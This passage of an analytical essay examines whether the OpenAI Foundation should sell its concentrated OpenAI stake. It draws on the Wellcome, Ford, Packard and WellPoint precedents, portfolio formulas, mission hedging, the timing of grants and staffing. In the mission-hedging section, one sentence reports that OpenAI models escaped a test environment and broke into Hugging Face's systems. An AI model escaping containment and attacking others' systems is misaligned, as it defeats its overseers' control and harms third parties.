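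The merger with Glaxo explains only a small part of the £12 billion that Guinness attributes to it. The Trust had £5.5 billion in 1994, and the takeover premium added about £1.2 billion. Most of the other £5 billion or so must have come from rising share prices, including that of the merged company, in which the Trust had kept a 4.7% stake. The Trust's growth since 1999 has also come from its investments, which have paid for its grants every year as well.

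### The Ford Foundation and the family's votes

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. After both men died in the 1940s, their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world (Fortune, 2024). It owned most of the Ford Motor Company by value but had no votes. Time's *Ford Stock for Sale* put the Foundation's holding at 3,089,908 non-voting shares. Henry Ford II, his brothers, his sister and his mother held all 172,645 voting shares.

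The Foundation wanted to diversify, but its shares were awkward to sell. The New York Stock Exchange would not list non-voting shares. But if the buyers got votes, the family would probably lose control of the company.

The family gave up 60% of the votes to the new investors, according to Time's *The Ford Family Sells*, and in return its share of the company's value rose by 1.74 percentage points. A contemporary writer quoted in Financial History (2017) put that gain at nearly $60 million. The Foundation owned nearly all the rest of the company, so it bore most of the cost, which was about 9% of what its sale raised.

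In January 1956 the Ford Foundation sold 10.2 million Ford Motor shares, about a fifth of the company, for $657.9 million. It was the largest offering of ordinary shares up to that time, according to Goldman Sachs, the bank that led it. Ford Motor sold no shares itself, so the proceeds went to the Foundation. The Foundation sold the rest of its shares in stages and had none left by 1974.

Diversification did not protect it from a general fall in the market. In 2002 its assets fell by 14% to $9.3 billion and it cut staff, while the median fall among 131 grantmakers was 9%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Wiggle Room*. The Packard Foundation fared much worse.

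### The Packard Foundation's losses

David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), left the David and Lucile Packard Foundation HP stock worth $5.4 billion in the late 1990s. The Foundation raised its giving quickly as the stock climbed. It planned to award $450 million in 1999, more than twice as much as two years earlier, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Packard Way*.

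HP's shares then fell 74%. Education Week (2002) reported that the Foundation's endowment had dropped from $13 billion in 1999 to about $3.7 billion. The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003) reports a drop from $17 billion in 2000 to $5.3 billion. The figures are probably from different dates, but both show a loss of about 70%.

The Foundation still had to honour grants it had already promised. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag*, it expected to pay out $406 million in 2002, only $57 million less than the year before, but to approve just $250 million in new grants, a cut of more than $400 million. Its 2003 budget was $200 million. The trustees asked managers to plan for possible budget cuts of 40% or 50%, according to the Chronicle's *Cutting Its Losses*. The layoffs came between October and December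 2002, and The Daily Record reported that the Foundation might lose half of its 160 staff.

No will or court prevented the Packard trustees from selling their HP shares, which investors traded in large amounts every day. The Foundation owned too little of HP to control it. In December 2001, when it owned 10.4%, it announced that it would vote against HP's $24.6 billion purchase of a rival, Compaq (Bergstein, 2001, *Packard Foundation stays out of Compaq-HP battle over deal*). HP completed the purchase five months later.

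The HP stock had made the Foundation rich, so the crash doesn't prove that keeping it was a bad bet from the start. The clearer mistake was raising grants to match the share price without selling enough shares to pay for them. In 2024 the Foundation had $8.55 billion in assets and $452 million in expenses, according to ProPublica's *David And Lucile Packard Foundation*. Those expenses are about the same in dollars as its grants in 2000, but US prices have risen by about 80% since then.

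### The sale that California required

Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that owned 80% of a listed company, WellPoint. In the 1990s Blue Cross wanted to become a for-profit business, as OpenAI did in 2025. The state regulator rejected the insurer's first figure for what it owed to charity. After negotiations, Blue Cross agreed to give all its assets, over $3.2 billion, to two new foundations, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004).

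One of them, the California HealthCare Foundation, received the whole 80% stake in May 1996. The conversion agreements directed it to sell the shares and pass 80% of the net proceeds to the other, the California Endowment. The HealthCare Foundation finished in less than five years.

| Date | Stake in WellPoint | Reported sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1996 | 80% | |
| June 1997 | 43% | |
| April 1998 | 33% | about $470 million that month |
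| January 2000 | 6.7% | $1.07 billion in the year to February 2000 |
| February 2001 | none | $438 million in the year to February 2001 |

Sources for the stakes and sales include the *Los Angeles Times* article *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998), a 2000 letter by WellPoint's lawyer Sivesind, and the California HealthCare Foundation's own report, *Health Care in California*. The California Endowment received $2.5 billion in all.

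By selling steadily, the foundation raised a good deal less than it would have if it had kept all its shares until the end. It got about $67 a share in April 1998, an average of $79 in the year to February 2000 and almost $100 the year after. But if it had held on, the California Endowment would have had to wait years for most of its money, and nobody knew in 1996 that the price would rise.

The foundation also had to give up voting power on a fixed timetable. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, which owned the brand name, wanted WellPoint to be independent of any large shareholder. California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) therefore limited the foundation to voting 50% of WellPoint's stock until May 1999 and 20% until May 2001, with a stricter limit after that. It had to place any shares above the limit with a trust company, which voted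 for the directors nominated through WellPoint's own process and, on most other matters, voted as the other shareholders did. The foundation kept the dividends on these shares and could order their sale at any time.

The foundation also had a minimum payout, although its tax class did not require one. According to its accounts, it had to distribute as much as a private foundation would, but was not liable for the tax on shortfalls. In the year to February 2001, its grants, programmes and running costs came to $42.9 million, or 5.4% of its average net assets. California has therefore already imposed the 5% rule on a charity that was not a private foundation.

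### Which of these conditions the OpenAI Foundation meets

The OpenAI Foundation can still sell its shares only to private buyers. Wellcome and the Ford Foundation solved this problem by selling their own shares to the public when their companies listed. The OpenAI Foundation could try the same when OpenAI lists, and it would be in a stronger position than the Ford Foundation, which had no votes and had to compensate the Ford family.

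Wellcome sold about a third of its company in one offering in 1992. The OpenAI Foundation owns a smaller fraction of OpenAI, but its stake is probably too large to sell in one offering, because it is worth roughly twice what investors paid for shares in Anthropic's listing.

Its legal position looks better than Wellcome's was in 1992. No founder's will requires it to keep the shares, and the main obstacle, the need for OpenAI's consent, should end after a listing.

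The OpenAI Foundation can also sell shares without giving up control, because its control does not depend on the shares it would sell. Wellcome's trustees had to give up majority control in 1992, and the Ford family had to give up most of its votes.

However, the trustees have to want to sell, and this is where the OpenAI Foundation looks weakest. Wellcome's governors were independent of the company, and they went to court because they thought their holding was too risky. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors are not independent of the company, and their chair has defended its concentrated holding. Packard's trustees could legally sell in a liquid market, but they held on until most of the money was gone.

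A deadline can make a foundation sell even if its trustees are reluctant, but the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have one. Wellcome and Ford sold without a deadline, but they took nine and eighteen years after their first sales to finish, even though their trustees wanted to diversify. The California HealthCare Foundation had to sell, and most of the proceeds were to go to another charity. California's regulator won those terms in 1996 because Blue Cross could not convert without the regulator's approval. The attorneys general had similar leverage over OpenAI until October 2025, but they used it to secure other terms.

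## How fast to sell and how fast to give

A foundation can sell its shares years before it gives the money away. The Wellcome Trust did this in 1992, when it put the proceeds of its sale into other companies' shares. The Packard Foundation raised its grants while keeping its HP shares. How fast to sell depends mostly on risk, while how fast to give depends on when a dollar does the most good. People arguing about the OpenAI Foundation often confuse the two by treating a good reason to sell as a reason to spend.

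### How much to keep in one company

In 1969 the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson worked out how much of an investor's wealth should go into a risky asset when the rest sits in something safe:

share to keep = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more the risky asset should earn each year, on average, than a safe one such as government bonds. Volatility is the typical size of a year's price swing, and variance is its square. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. Having twice as much money makes the next dollar half as useful at a risk aversion of 1, and a quarter as useful at 2.

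As Johns Hopkins University's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* shows, the formula comes from a trade-off:

benefit = share × excess return − ½ × risk aversion × share² × variance

The return from a risky asset grows in proportion to its share of the portfolio, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of that share. The first few percent therefore add a useful return and hardly any penalty. The net benefit peaks where holding slightly more would add as much penalty as return, and solving for that point gives the formula.

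Suppose OpenAI's shares will beat bonds by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 60%. The variance is 0.6², or 0.36, so the share to keep is:

- at a risk aversion of 1: 10% ÷ (1 × 0.36) = 28%
- at a risk aversion of 2: 10% ÷ (2 × 0.36) = 14%

The OpenAI Foundation keeps close to 100% of its assets in OpenAI shares. To get down to 28%, it would have to sell about $137 billion of its $190 billion in shares. Selling that much would take about four years at the Rule 144 limit after a listing.

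High volatility does so much damage because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. A share that rises 60% one year and falls 60% the next has lost 36% of its value. With the figures above, a holder who kept everything in OpenAI for ten years would end up, on average, with 2.7 times as much as a bondholder. But that average depends on a few enormous successes, and in the median case the holder would have less than half as much as the bondholder.

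The 60% volatility is a guess, because OpenAI's shares have no daily price. Options traders expected the same volatility for the chipmaker Nvidia when *AI stocks could crash* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. That implied a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would more than halve within a year. Nvidia makes large profits and OpenAI makes losses, so 60% is not obviously too high. But Michael Dickens (2022) found in *The Risk of Concentrating Wealth in a Single Asset* that the largest 1% of US companies had an average volatility of only 27% between 1960 and 2015, and the next largest group averaged 40%. With a volatility of 40% and a risk aversion of 1, the formula would let the Foundation keep 63% of its wealth in OpenAI.

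The formula is also too favorable to holding OpenAI shares in one respect, because it compares them only with a safe asset. The Foundation could instead buy shares in thousands of other companies. Dickens found that a single company's stock earns about the same on average as the whole market, with two to three times the risk.

The Foundation probably can't sell its warrant, which makes its position more extreme. At a risk aversion of 2, the Foundation would still have too much exposure to OpenAI even if it sold every ordinary share.

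### Can a charity afford more risk than a person?

The usual reply is that a charity should care less about risk, because a second million dollars does little for a person's happiness but buys about as many malaria nets as the first. Tomasik (2016) argues that donors to large charities that can easily expand should be roughly neutral about risk. The forum post *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* treats a risk aversion of 1 as fairly cautious for charitable projects.

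Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, estimated a risk aversion of about 0.38 for the health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. This means that each 10% rise in spending makes the next dollar about 3.8% less effective. At that figure, the OpenAI Foundation could keep 73% of its wealth in OpenAI under the formula, so it should still sell more than a quarter of its shares.

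Trammell (2023), in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, argues that 0.38 is too low for investment decisions because it assumes that everyone else's spending stays the same. In a market crash, other donors lose money too and poor people may have less to spend on themselves, so each remaining dollar does more good. He concludes that philanthropists should take only slightly more investment risk than ordinary savers. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that foreign aid, government health budgets and subsistence farming don't follow the stock market from year to year.

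The reply is convincing for malaria but much less so for AI safety, where several of the largest donors hold their wealth in AI shares. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, Jack Lewars (2026) warns that an AI crash would hit most of the effective altruism movement's funders at once. A charitable dollar would do the most good then, but only donors who had diversified would still have money to give.

Dickens allows one exception to his advice against holding a single asset. A donor with shares in a private company that few other donors can buy might keep them, because this spreads the risk across all charitable money. The OpenAI Foundation seems to fit, since it probably owns most of the OpenAI stock that is meant for charity. But much of the other new charitable money is in Anthropic shares, which would probably fall in the same crash as OpenAI's. Keeping the OpenAI shares would therefore protect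 charity mainly against one of the two companies overtaking the other.

### Do insiders know better?

OpenAI's directors may expect much more than 10% a year. To justify keeping everything in OpenAI under the formula, the expected return above bonds would have to reach risk aversion times variance. That is 36% a year at a risk aversion of 1, and 72% at 2.

| Risk aversion | 10% excess return | 20% excess return |
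| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38 | 73% | over 100% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% |
| 2 | 14% | 28% |

The table gives the share to keep at 60% volatility. A figure over 100% means that the investor should borrow to buy more.

Insiders who keep their shares are sometimes right. Lewars reports that when Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell in April 2026, so many held on that buyers could not get as many shares as they wanted. The company's value has since risen a great deal. But he also cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 US shares since 1926, which found that most earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, and that 4% of companies account for the whole market's net gain. Many of the other 96% must also have had insiders who were confident in them.

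Directors who are optimistic about AI in general can bet on it more safely by owning shares in many AI companies. In his work on AI investing, Dickens assumed a volatility of 25% for such a basket. AI shares may well be more volatile than that now. Even at 35%, an investor with a risk aversion of 2 could keep 41% in the basket under the formula, about three times as much as in OpenAI alone. To justify keeping nearly everything in OpenAI, the directors need to believe that it will beat its rivals by a wide margin.

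Individuals who diversify often pay tax on their gains, and Dickens estimates that they need about 3 to 10 years to make up for that tax. The Foundation would owe no tax on the sale.

### Mission hedging

AI shares might also gain value when a charity most needs money. Brigitte Roth Tran, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, named this strategy "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). One of her examples is a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. The shares gain value if smoking rises, when the foundation needs more money, and lose value if smoking falls, when it needs less. Similarly, a charity that works on the dangers of AI could hold AI shares, which should rise if AI advances quickly.

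In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first invests its money. An event then changes both the size of the problem and the price of the shares, and the foundation spends everything it has on the problem. If it moves a little money from asset B to asset A, the good it expects to do changes by:

covariance(value of a dollar, return on A − return on B) + average value of a dollar × expected (return on A − return on B)

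Covariance measures how much two things rise and fall together. Here it is positive if A tends to do better than B when a dollar does more good. The second part is the ordinary difference in returns, which can outweigh the hedge.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and a dollar does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case. A charity puts $100 into AI shares that will be worth $150 if progress is fast and $50 if it is slow. It can expect to do (150 × 3 + 50 × 1) ÷ 2 = 250 units of good. With $100 in cash, it can expect to do (100 × 3 + 100 × 1) ÷ 2 = 200. The average amount of money is the same, but the shares are worth more when each dollar does more good.

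This works only if money does more good when the problem is worse. That is true of a programme that solves a fixed fraction of the problem, such as an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in fifty to quit. Trammell points out that it may not be true of AI, because AI companies might boom in the cases where people have AI under control, and extra money for safety would then do less good.

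Roth Tran also assumes that the foundation's investment doesn't make the problem worse. She cites a study which found that ethical investors would need to make up at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company to push it to clean up. Most foundations are far too small to reach that share, but the OpenAI Foundation owns about 22% of OpenAI. Most of the foundation's influence comes from its Class N stock, though, so selling ordinary shares would probably change the company's behaviour very little. Another danger Roth Tran mentions is that staff whose salaries depend on a company's shares may not fight that company as hard.

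She told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations." Universities, for instance, have goals too broad for it. The OpenAI Foundation's work on AI resilience fits the strategy reasonably well. Its work on curing diseases fits less well, unless faster AI progress makes each research dollar more productive.

### When the hedge fails

A crash caused by a slowdown in AI does not harm a mission hedger, because the problem shrinks along with the money. But AI shares can also crash because interest rates rise or investors stop lending, while AI keeps advancing. OpenAI's shares can also fall because a rival builds better models. In either of these cases, the Foundation would lose money while the danger stayed the same or grew.

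A scandal at the company would be worse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that the attack lasted a weekend and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. A more harmful accident could bring lawsuits and bans that cut OpenAI's share price. The Foundation would then have the least money when the public most needed protection from OpenAI's products. Shares in many AI companies, or in the chipmakers that supply them, would be a better hedge against this than OpenAI's.

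The harm could also arrive before the Foundation can spend the money. Suppose the charity in the example above can sell only a fifth of its shares in time if AI advances fast. It would then have $30 to spend in that case instead of $150, and its expected good would fall from 250 units to 70, below the 200 it would get from holding cash. This is a serious problem for the OpenAI Foundation, which could need years to sell its shares.

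Dickens tested the idea in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. He compared an index of semiconductor companies with the scores of AI models on standard tests between 2008 and 2021. The correlation was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that two things move in step. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies of all kinds, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.15. He estimated the yearly volatility of AI progress at 4% to 20%. At 20%, a hedge would need a correlation of about 0.25 to beat a diversified global portfolio, and at 10% it would need 0.5. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not add this kind of hedge.

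His data end before any large company made most of its money from AI models, and OpenAI's value probably follows AI progress more closely than chip shares did before 2022. He also compared hedging with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, and thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge a little. Both points make the case for hedging stronger for the OpenAI Foundation than his main result suggests. But he was asking whether donors with no hedge should add a small one. The Foundation already has almost all its wealth in the hedge, and even a good case for mission hedging would support keeping only part of it there.

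### One boom and one crash

On the giving side, the arithmetic is one line:

assets next year = (1 + growth) × assets this year − grants

A foundation's endowment grows whenever its investment gains exceed its grants. A foundation with $190 billion that gives away $1 billion a year gets richer if its shares rise by more than about 0.5% a year.

The table below compares three plans over five years, each starting with $190 billion. In the boom, OpenAI's shares rise 30% every year. In the crash, they fall 60% in the first year and then rise 5% a year. Other investments earn 5% a year throughout. The table leaves out the warrant.

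| Plan | Boom: given | Boom: left | Crash: given | Crash: left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the shares, give $1 billion a year | $5 billion | $696 billion | $5 billion | $87 billion |
| Keep the shares, give $20 billion a year | $100 billion | $525 billion | $82 billion | nothing |
| Sell 72% first, give $20 billion a year | $100 billion | $262 billion | $100 billion | $90 billion |

In the crash, the foundation that sold first gives away twenty times as much as the one that kept its shares and gave $1 billion a year, and still ends up slightly richer. In the boom, selling first costs it $263 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could not sell 72% at once today, so the third plan is an upper limit on the effect of selling.

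The foundation in the second plan would probably cut its grants after the crash, as Packard did, rather than run out of money. But Trammell notes that cuts are disruptive, because charities have to move offices and their staff have to find new jobs. Lewars thinks a single grant the donor can't follow up is often worse than no grant. He advises donors to work out how much they can securely commit over two years. For a foundation giving $20 billion a year, that would mean keeping about $40 billion in assets safer than AI shares.

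### Manheim's case for tens of billions a year

When the OpenAI Foundation announced its $1 billion goal in March 2026, David Manheim (2026) argued in *$1 billion is not enough* that the Foundation should give away tens of billions a year. He claimed that faster spending made sense in each of three possible futures. If OpenAI keeps growing, the Foundation can give heavily and still get richer. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, everyone will be so rich that the Foundation's money will matter much less, so it should spend now. If AI is a bubble, the Foundation should sell at today's prices while it can.

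The bubble is a reason for the Foundation to sell its shares, but not to spend the proceeds. Once it held cash, a crash could no longer reduce its wealth, and its money would do more good afterwards because other donors would be poorer.

The growth argument is partly right. A foundation that wants its endowment to stay level can give away what it gains. On $190 billion, that is $19 billion a year at 10% growth and $28.5 billion at 15%, so giving "tens of billions" doesn't require extraordinary growth. Manheim goes further in the discussion below his essay, assuming that OpenAI's value more than doubles every year and reaches 100 times its present level in six years. The Foundation's $150 billion would become $15 trillion, and giving $20 billion a year would reduce that by only about 13%. The yearly equation gives a similar figure, 11%. The same grants would reduce the final endowment by 35%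 at 30% growth and by 58% at 10% growth.

For the Foundation's stake to be worth $15 trillion, OpenAI would have to be worth about $58 trillion even without dilution, roughly half of the world's annual output. Its valuation would also have to keep growing as fast as it did in the months before Manheim wrote, when it rose from $500 billion to $730 billion, not counting new investment.

It has not kept up that pace so far. Manheim pointed to revenue that was tripling every year, but OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July, according to Lewars, and AI shares fell again in the autumn. At 60% volatility, a 30% swing within three months is ordinary, so these falls don't prove that long-run growth is over. But they are a good reason not to plan grants around a doubling every year.

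Manheim's estimate of how much good the money could do also looks too optimistic. GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000, and he suggests they might do it for $6,000 with ten times the money. If the cost rises with spending to the power of 0.38, as Open Philanthropy estimates, ten times the spending would raise it to about $12,000, which would still be an excellent use of money.

### Giving later

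The comparison between giving now and giving later comes down to this. Give now if:

good done by a dollar today > (1 + growth) × good done by a dollar next year

If the endowment grows 10% a year, waiting a year to give is better unless a dollar given next year does at least 9% less good than a dollar given now. At 30% growth, the threshold is 23%.

Michael Townsend, replying to Manheim, asked whether grantees would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years. Manheim answered that the Foundation would struggle to spend $15 trillion well. Which of them is right depends on the risk aversion used in the portfolio formula. At a risk aversion of 1, each dollar does a hundredth as much good when a foundation has 100 times the money, so waiting for that growth brings no benefit. At 0.38, waiting would do about 17 times as much good. Manheim's figure of $6,000 a life implies a risk aversion below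 0.38, so his optimism about spending large sums well weakens his argument for spending them soon.

Once the Foundation has diversified, its money would earn perhaps 5% a year, so the endowment's growth would be a weaker reason to wait. The case for waiting would then have to rest on learning and on a shortage of good projects.

Learning to give away large sums takes time. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and did not direct more than $1 billion in a year until 2025. He would not call $1 billion a timid start for a new foundation, which also has to hire people to judge the grants. He suggested that the foundation publish growth targets, such as reaching the 5% benchmark by 2028.

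Good projects are also getting harder to find in the safest kinds of charity. Lewars reports that GiveWell has lowered its bar for funding from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times because more money is available. He expects AI safety to be very well funded next year too. If new projects keep appearing, as Trammell suggests they may, a foundation that waits will have more to choose from. But if other donors' money grows faster than the supply of projects, later dollars will do less good, which is a reason to give early. A 25% drop like GiveWell's, if it took only a year, would cancel out 33% investment growth.

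### Giving now

The strongest reason to hurry comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as expecting the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Work on making AI safe may do most of its good before such systems spread, so a year's delay could reduce the value of a dollar spent on it by far more than 9%. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and directors who agree with him would find it hard to defend a slow start on AI resilience.

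Häberli doubts that the other directors share Altman's view. Manheim replies that, if so, they are irresponsible to let him make ever larger bets on scaling up AI. That is a fair criticism of their work on the company's board, but it doesn't show that the Foundation should spend faster, since a director who expects AGI in 2040 could reasonably build up grants over several years.

The benefits of early giving can also compound. A child who survives malaria may grow up to work and support a family, and a research result gives other scientists something to build on. If Wellcome had waited ten years to fund the Sanger Centre's work on the human genome, it might have had more money, but someone else would have done the work. It is very hard to say whether such benefits grow faster than 5% a year, and the answer surely differs between malaria nets and laboratories.

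The Foundation can give more before it builds up its own staff. Manheim suggests that in the meantime it pass money to GiveWell, GiveDirectly (which sends cash to poor households) or Coefficient Giving's funds. This answers much of the argument from learning, at least in global health, where those organisations already have a track record. It helps less with AI resilience, where fewer grantmakers have one.

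### What would settle the timing

The next price that outside investors pay for OpenAI shares will be the best evidence about growth, especially if it comes from a stock market listing. If the shares then trade with a volatility near 30% instead of 60%, the portfolio formula will give a stock holding about four times as large. If they swing as much as Nvidia's have, the directors will need to explain what return they expect and why.

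To decide how fast to give, the Foundation would benefit most from knowing how many strong proposals it turns down for lack of money. If it turns down many, it should give more now. If it struggles to find enough, it has a reason to wait, provided it has sold enough shares that waiting doesn't leave its wealth dependent on OpenAI. It could also compare the results of its first $1 billion in grants with those of established grantmakers. If its grants do about as well, it has little left to learn by going slowly.

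The directors could also publish when they expect AGI and which of their programmes would matter less afterwards. The Foundation should fund those programmes first, from cash it already holds, because it may not be able to sell its shares before the directors expect AGI to arrive.

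## Building an organisation that can give away billions

Even a foundation with plenty of cash needs staff to find projects, judge them, agree terms with recipients and check what happened to the money. The OpenAI Foundation announced its first senior staff in March 2026, five months after it received its shares. In August it was advertising more than 20 jobs and described its team as "still small".

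### What a grant involves

One of the Foundation's grants will pay the University of North Carolina (UNC) to collect data for personalised cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to attack markers on the surface of their tumour. Researchers mostly predict these markers from the tumour's genetic sequence, because measuring them directly is difficult and expensive. UNC will measure them across hundreds of tumours and check how strongly patients' immune systems react (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

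The Foundation's staff have to decide what they are looking for before they can choose a project like this. Mahajan and Trefethen favour data that is scarce, that measures something directly, or that follows a biological process across several steps. They published these preferences to help researchers decide whether to apply, which should also reduce the number of proposals staff receive that have little chance of funding.

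Someone then has to judge the science, which for UNC means knowing whether the measurements will work, whether another laboratory is already making them and whether the budget is reasonable. Few people can answer these questions for every disease, so foundations ask outside scientists. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen thanks external reviewers for their help with the Foundation's first research programme.

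The remaining work is administrative, and the OpenAI Foundation's advertisement for a *Head of Grant Operations* describes it in detail. Whoever gets the job will check each recipient's finances, management, legal position and reputation, then negotiate a contract covering payments, deadlines and reports. After the first payment, they will read the reports, chase late ones and renegotiate the terms when plans change. Grants abroad take extra work because a US funder usually has to confirm that a foreign group is equivalent to a US charity or closely monitor its spending.

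Finding out whether a grant did any good takes the longest. UNC could finish collecting its data within a few years, but it may take ten more to learn whether the data led to better vaccines. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, want to judge help for displaced workers by whether those workers end up with better and more stable work. To do that, researchers would have to follow them for years and compare them with similar people who got no help.

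Much of this work takes about as long for a small grant as for a large one. The Foundation's latest grants to community groups average about $307,000, while its first Alzheimer's grants average more than $16 million. Giving away $1 billion would take about 3,300 grants of the smaller size, or 60 of the larger.

An old recruitment notice on the job board GrabJobs, apparently for Coefficient Giving, gives an idea of how much one person can handle. After a year in the job, a programme associate working on AI risk could expect to be responsible for more than $10 million of grants annually, and a senior associate might handle more than $25 million. At those rates, a foundation would need 40 to 100 such people to give away $1 billion a year, plus lawyers, accountants and managers to support them.

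### The Foundation's record since 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million for community groups. According to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it awarded $40.5 million of this that December, nearly all of its giving for the year, to 208 groups that could spend the money as they liked.

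The $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience still has no timetable. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that it lacked one, and in June 2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, expected the money to follow "in the years ahead".

In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced a goal of spending at least $1 billion over the following year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The money was for four areas: medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Beaty (2026) covered the announcement in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, with a headline that focused on the jobs AI may destroy.

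Taylor also introduced five senior staff, three of whom had worked for OpenAI, the company that the Foundation oversees. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient Giving, took charge of medical research. Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, was to run a programme that helps nonprofits use AI. Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer, and Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, became director of operations.

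The board was also looking for an executive director to run the whole organisation. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported on 23 June that the post was still empty. The Foundation has since announced several programmes and new board members, but no executive director.

By late November the OpenAI Foundation had 14 openings on its careers page. Several of the August vacancies were no longer listed, so it had probably filled some of them. It was still looking for a head of its Alzheimer's programme, a director of grant operations, a senior grants officer and two accountants. In its job advert *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, it also sought a "founding grantmaker", which suggests that nobody was doing that job full time.

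The Foundation doesn't publish its headcount. At least seven people have taken named posts or launched programmes for it, and the vacancies suggest a staff of dozens rather than hundreds. Even an exact number could leave out some of the people doing its work, because OpenAI has to lend it staff at no cost. For example, a company researcher who spends a month reviewing safety proposals would not appear on the Foundation's payroll.

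### How much of the $1 billion has arrived

A foundation can announce a sum before it has chosen any recipients. Once its board has approved grants to specific recipients, it owes the money under contract, usually in instalments. A laboratory with a three-year grant of $30 million may receive only $10 million in the first year.

The table gives the largest sums that the Foundation has announced for 2026, with their status at the time of the announcement.

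| Programme | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Committed in May, first projects due later in the year |
| AI resilience | over $130 million | In June, staff were finalising the grants |
| Public data for health | over $125 million | First group of recipients chosen by September |
| Alzheimer's research | over $100 million | In April, staff were finalising grants to six institutions |
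| Using AI to improve health | $100 million | Committed in August |
| Community groups | $59.5 million | $9.5 million completed the 2025 fund, and 163 groups shared $50 million in October |

Makanju reports the $100 million for health in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the October round.

These sums total about $765 million. The Foundation had named or was finalising recipients for about $415 million, and had set aside the other $350 million for grants it had yet to choose. By December, it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

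So the Foundation has approved at least $235 million more than it has announced in these six programmes. If the $1 billion covers only grants to particular recipients, the gap could be as much as $585 million. Some of the unannounced money may have gone to newer projects, such as weather and crop forecasts for small farmers, or to more resilience grants. The Foundation has not published a full list, so outsiders can't tell how much each programme has received.

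The Foundation met its March goal about four months early. At the same pace, it would approve $1.5 billion a year and take almost 17 years to reach its $25 billion commitment, even if every dollar counted towards it. Only the resilience, health data and Alzheimer's grants clearly count, and they total about $355 million, or 1.4% of the commitment.

### Grants per employee

Grantmakers vary widely in how many people they employ for each dollar they give. The staff numbers below are rounded, and the organisations count staff and giving differently.

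| Grantmaker | Giving in a year | Staff | Giving per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellcome (average under its 2022 plan) | £1.6 billion, or $2.1 billion | a little over 1,000 | about $2 million |
| Gates Foundation (2026 budget) | $9 billion | about 2,400 | about $4 million |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation (paid in 2025) | $1.2 billion | perhaps 250 | about $5 million |
| Coefficient Giving (2025) | over $1 billion | about 150 | about $7 million |
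| MacKenzie Scott (2025) | $7.1 billion | unpublished, but very few | probably over $70 million |

Wellcome looks inefficient partly because it runs a museum and a library and employs its own investment managers. The Gates Foundation's budget includes its running costs, and many of its employees work directly with governments and drug companies. It plans to cut up to 500 jobs by 2030, which would raise its budget per employee to almost $5 million.

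The Novo Nordisk Foundation's staff number is an estimate. Its running costs in 2024 were about DKK 0.5 billion, enough to pay roughly 250 people if half went on salaries of around DKK 1 million. The estimate excludes the people who manage its investments, who work for Novo Holdings. Coefficient Giving saves work by relying on GiveWell's research for a large part of its global health grants. Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, hires consultants to do much of what a foundation's staff would do. Her figure is based on the assumption that fewer than 100 people work on her giving.

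If the OpenAI Foundation has 50 staff, it is approving about $30 million in grants per employee each year, several times as much as Coefficient Giving. This is partly because it makes large grants to well-known research institutions. To spend the $8.35 billion a year that the law would require of a private foundation, it would need about 1,200 people at Coefficient Giving's ratio of staff to spending, and more than 2,000 at the Gates Foundation's.

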